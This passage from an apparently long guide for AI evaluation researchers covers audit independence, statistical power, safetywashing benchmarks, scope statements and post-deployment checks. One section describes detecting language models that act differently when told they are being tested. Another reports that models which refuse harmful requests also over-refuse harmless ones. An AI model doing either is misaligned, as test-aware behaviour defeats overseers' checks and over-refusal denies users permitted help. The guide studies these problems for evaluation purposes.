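The researcher should first find out what is keeping the system out of use, preferably from a document such as a statute, a court order, a company policy or the minutes of the meeting where someone rejected deployment. If the project addresses the objection recorded there, a good result will probably help to get the system deployed. If nothing is keeping the system out of use, the work has no licensing effect.

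One warning sign is a sponsor who can describe the test in detail but can't name the objection to the deployment. Another is that most opponents would still object after a perfect result. The researcher can find this out by asking them what result would change their minds.

Many sponsors openly want a licensing effect. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) presents shared ways to understand AI systems as a means to "build trust and support confident adoption". It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of governments formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that credible outside audits would lead to wider investment and deployment. There is nothing wrong with this aim, which drug trials share, but a test used to increase confidence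 must also be able to reduce it.

The researcher needs to know who will decide on deployment and what they would do with a bad result. The UK AI Security Institute relays advice from its French counterpart that evaluators with limited resources should first determine whether a test is relevant to a decision. The researcher can ask the decision-maker to write down, before the data arrive, what they would do at each of several possible results. If they would deploy the system whatever the result, the test is only for show. A signed supply contract or a launch date a week after the report is due suggests the same.

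Evidence about whether someone would deploy the system anyway has opposite implications for testers and engineers. If deployment is certain, a test can't prevent it, but a repair will protect people who would otherwise face the unrepaired system. In the earlier example of the dangerous valley, the repair was worthwhile if the chance of deployment without it was at least 23%.

Researchers who want to do the work have an incentive to overestimate the chance that the system would be deployed without it. Writing down an estimate before accepting the money helps, as does asking an opponent of the system for theirs. A sponsor who tells recruits that the project can't go ahead without them, and tells critics that it would go ahead regardless, is misleading one of the two groups.

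Finally, the researcher should list the objections to the deployment that would remain even after a good result. If the researcher knows how to measure everything on the list, it is probably incomplete. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of algorithm auditors, recommends that audits directly involve the people a system is most likely to harm.

### What to agree in writing

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audits of AI with audits in fields such as finance, food and pollution. They concluded that an outside audit may be no better than an internal one if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a 2026 proposal for grading audits, notes that the audited party still pays for most outside audits of algorithms.

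Raji and colleagues cite the best evidence that it matters who pays an auditor, a two-year randomised trial of environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories usually paid their own auditors, but when the money came from a common pool instead, the auditors' reports were more accurate. The new system also assigned auditors to factories at random and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings, so the source of payment may not explain the whole improvement.

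Two makers of hiring software helped shape their own audits. Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors asked. HireVue commissioned an audit and controlled its scope and publicity, and readers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see the report. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned in 2022 that audits with unclear standards can amount to audit washing.

A researcher can reduce these problems by getting a few terms into the contract:

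- **A stopping condition.** It should name a number and what will follow, for instance that the team will publicly recommend against deployment if the error rate for any group exceeds 2%. Amsterdam had no such limit for Smart Check.
- **The right to publish.** The deployer may have a month to correct factual errors and remove genuine secrets, but it may not veto the report or choose which results appear.
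- **Independence from the deployer.** The fee should not depend on the result, and the researcher should not be hoping to sell the same client other services. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which financial auditors did worse work for clients who were willing to buy more from them.

A deployer that expects a good result gives up little by accepting these terms, so a refusal is informative.

Paying researchers from a pool would help in AI too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the leading companies contribute to a common fund that their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would start. An assessor would then depend less on any one company but would still depend on the industry.

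Independence also matters when the auditor is itself an AI system. Suppose the developer's checks and an AI auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults will get past both. If the auditor runs on a similar model and the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of faults will get past both.

### What the test could have missed

"No significant difference" means little unless the researcher also reports how large a difference the test could have detected. For two equal groups, a rough formula for the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is

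d = 4 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the typical error rate and n is the number of people in each group. With an error rate of 5% and 500 people per group, d is about 3.9 percentage points. Error rates of 4% and 6% would differ by half as much, so the test would probably miss the difference. Halving d takes four times as many people.

If a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A model that behaves well in all 300 trials of a test may still fail 1% of the time, which is a lot for a product with millions of users.

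In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report the limits of their study well. After controlling for the models' general knowledge, they found no link between three safety scores for AI agents and success at ordinary tasks. But they do not claim that no link exists, because they tested only about 20 models and could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

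The test should also take place in the setting where people will use the system, with the same kinds of user, data and threshold. Smart Check looked fair on old applications but failed on new ones. If the only realistic test is a live trial, it should be small and easy to stop, and any harm should be easy to put right.

People and models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspections. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to detect similar behaviour in language models. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be very cautious, sometimes only on certain kinds of question, and then looked for odd patterns of answers, such as passing hard items and failing easy ones. This caught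 at least 80% of the models that were cautious only on some questions, using a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models. A model that hid its behaviour more skilfully might escape detection.

### Does the safety score just measure capability?

Some safety scores rise whenever models become more capable. A developer can then train a larger model, report the higher score and present it as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to check whether a safety score has this problem.

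They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of those scores that varied most between the models. This sum captured 71% of the variation and served as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and again by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If there are no ties, the formula is

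ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where d is now the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Suppose the models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

Ren and colleagues called a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The table gives some of their results, with every score arranged so that higher means safer.

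| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
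| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. This result describes models that are now old, but researchers can repeat the test on newer ones.

A property that correlates highly with capability can still be important, since a model that knows more medicine will mislead fewer patients. But a better score is then poor evidence that any safety work succeeded. To show that it did, a researcher can apply the technique to one model and check that its safety score rises by more than any gain in capability would explain. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have a low correlation. A strongly negative correlation suggests that the next, more capable model will do worse, so a good result may soon be out of date.

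Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a broader check with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently, and some tracked capability more closely than they tracked one another. For example, accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

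The result also depends on the metric and the number of models. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that models correctly identified correlated at only 0.16, although the figure had been 0.85 for the first nine models. On R-Judge's headline metric, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

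Researchers should distrust any single "safety" score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models and found that one underlying factor explained only 47% of the differences in scores. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. A developer can therefore raise one safety score by lowering another and publish only the first.

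### What to publish

A scope statement sets out what was tested and what the result does not support. For an imaginary hiring tool, it might read:

> We compared error rates for 1,000 men and 1,000 women applying for warehouse jobs. We would probably have missed a difference of less than 3 percentage points. We did not test the tool for other jobs or on disabled applicants, or check whether it picks better workers. This result no longer applies if the supplier retrains the model or the employer changes the pass mark.

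Courts sometimes enforce such limits. Crime laboratories use software to estimate how strongly a DNA mixture points to a suspect, and they must first establish which kinds of sample the software handles reliably. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* cites two American federal cases in which the court excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had established.

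The same study examined five laboratories' audits of this software. All five audits could be said to meet the national standard, but no laboratory used the errors it found to set limits on the software's use. This was partly because the standard called for laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they could do with little or no testing. In another case, a judge treated compliance with such standards as a reason to admit the evidence. An audit that sets no limits on use can therefore help to legitimize uses that nobody tested.

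Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, which can happen within days or weeks for AI. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends publishing enough for readers to judge a test's quality and limits. Evaluators may still need to withhold details that would help an attacker.

The researcher should also watch how others use the result. Clearview AI once advertised that its facial recognition was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to the ACLU's accuracy methodology. The ACLU, which opposes the technology, publicly rejected the comparison. A researcher whose test appears in an advertisement or a minister's speech should correct any exaggeration quickly and in public, because the people repeating the claim are unlikely to read a revised paper. The researcher's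 contract should allow such corrections.

### After deployment

A year later, the researcher should compare the system in use with the one they tested, including how many people it affects, what it is used for, its threshold and its software version. If an audit covered 2,000 warehouse applicants and the tool now screens two million people for all kinds of jobs, the audit provides very little evidence about its present use. The researcher should also check whether the deployer kept its promises, such as reporting errors or having a person review each decision.

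Outsiders can do some of this without the company's help. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used short sets of questions to detect when an online service had replaced one language model with another.

Complaints are useful too, but their absence proves little. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that people in poorer and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems to city services. People also may not know that an algorithm was involved. Usage data is much easier to get if the researcher asked for it in the original contract, when the deployer still needed something from the researcher.

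### When the warnings appear

The mildest response is to change the project. A team asked only for a bias test can insist on also testing whether the system works, or on comparing it with a cheaper, less intrusive alternative. An engineer can work on a danger that would remain after release instead of the one holding up the release.

Researchers can also show decision-makers which problems are being neglected. A short memo listing objections the test did not address may do more good than a better test. But researchers can't expect to get every problem across. Wei Dai lists many neglected problems in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* and admits feeling somewhat hopeless about making decision-makers understand them all, even with the greatest plausible effort.

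A researcher who publishes independently controls the questions and the wording. The Gender Shades audit needed no permission from the companies whose software it tested. But outsiders usually have less access to a system and may face legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying how it delivered advertisements. Employees risk more than outsiders do. Raji and colleagues report that Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models.

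The last option is to refuse the work, which may leave it to less careful people. American doctors' refusal to take part in executions has not ended them, and prison staff with less training have sometimes struggled to insert the needles. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone video for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and for several years promised not to build AI for weapons, but other contractors continued the project.

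The valley example can show when refusing the work makes sense. Suppose nobody will deploy the system without safety work. A careful researcher would cut the risk to 5%, and the developer would then deploy, leaving society 30 worse off. A less careful replacement would cut it only to 9%, but the developer would still deploy, leaving society 70 worse off. Refusing leaves society 30 better off if nobody else takes the job, and 40 worse off if the replacement does. On these figures, refusing is the better choice only if the chance of a replacement is below 30/70, or about 43%.

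So refusal is most useful when the skill is rare or many people refuse together. Explaining the refusal publicly also helps, because it warns the next candidate and alerts outsiders to the problem. The example leaves out what the researcher gives up by refusing, such as their salary and their influence over later decisions.

### Two studies put through the procedure

| Check | NPL study of police cameras | OpenAI study of gpt-oss |
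|---|---|---|
| Objection addressed | Unequal errors, but not mass scanning | Dangerous capabilities |
| Effect of a bad result | Probably a different threshold, not an end to the cameras | Perhaps a cancelled release, if the result was clearly bad |
| Deployment without the study | Likely in London | Likely, given OpenAI's announcement and its competitors |
| Independence | The police paid an outside institute | OpenAI tested its own model, and outsiders reviewed the methods |
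| If the result lapses | Police can switch the cameras off | Nobody can recall the model |

Judging by these answers, the NPL study was worth doing. The clearest warning came after publication, when the police overstated the result. Prominently stating the smallest difference the test could detect would have made their claims harder to defend.

The gpt-oss release was irreversible, so nearly all the scrutiny had to come before it. This was the most serious warning sign, and it was present from the start. An outside reviewer could reasonably have taken part while insisting that OpenAI publish the thresholds for its decision. Brundage and colleagues count the outside review among several promising but early developments.

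### Where the procedure gives no clear answer

The procedure works best for a particular system with an identifiable decision-maker, and is much less useful for basic research. When researchers began developing RLHF, there was no chatbot awaiting release and nobody to ask what a bad result would change. By the time such a product exists, the research is usually public and the researchers have no say in how companies use it.

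Asking these questions can also fail when many people each do a small part of the work. If 20 engineers each fix one fault, each can truthfully say that their fix did not get the system deployed. The questions then make sense only when asked about the whole team, and a junior engineer may not know what the others are doing or be able to stop them.

Even with a single system, a researcher often has to guess the chance that someone would deploy it anyway. If reasonable guesses run from 10% to 60% and the break-even point is 23%, the calculation can't show whether the project is worthwhile. The researcher can then look for a version that would be worthwhile at either end of the range, such as one that reduces the risk much further before release.

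The procedure also can't determine whether an objection that no test can answer should keep a system out of use. It can only show that the objection remains. A researcher who shares the objection has a reason to refuse the work even if someone else is certain to do it, while one who doesn't may do the work in good conscience, as long as they don't present their result as answering the objection.
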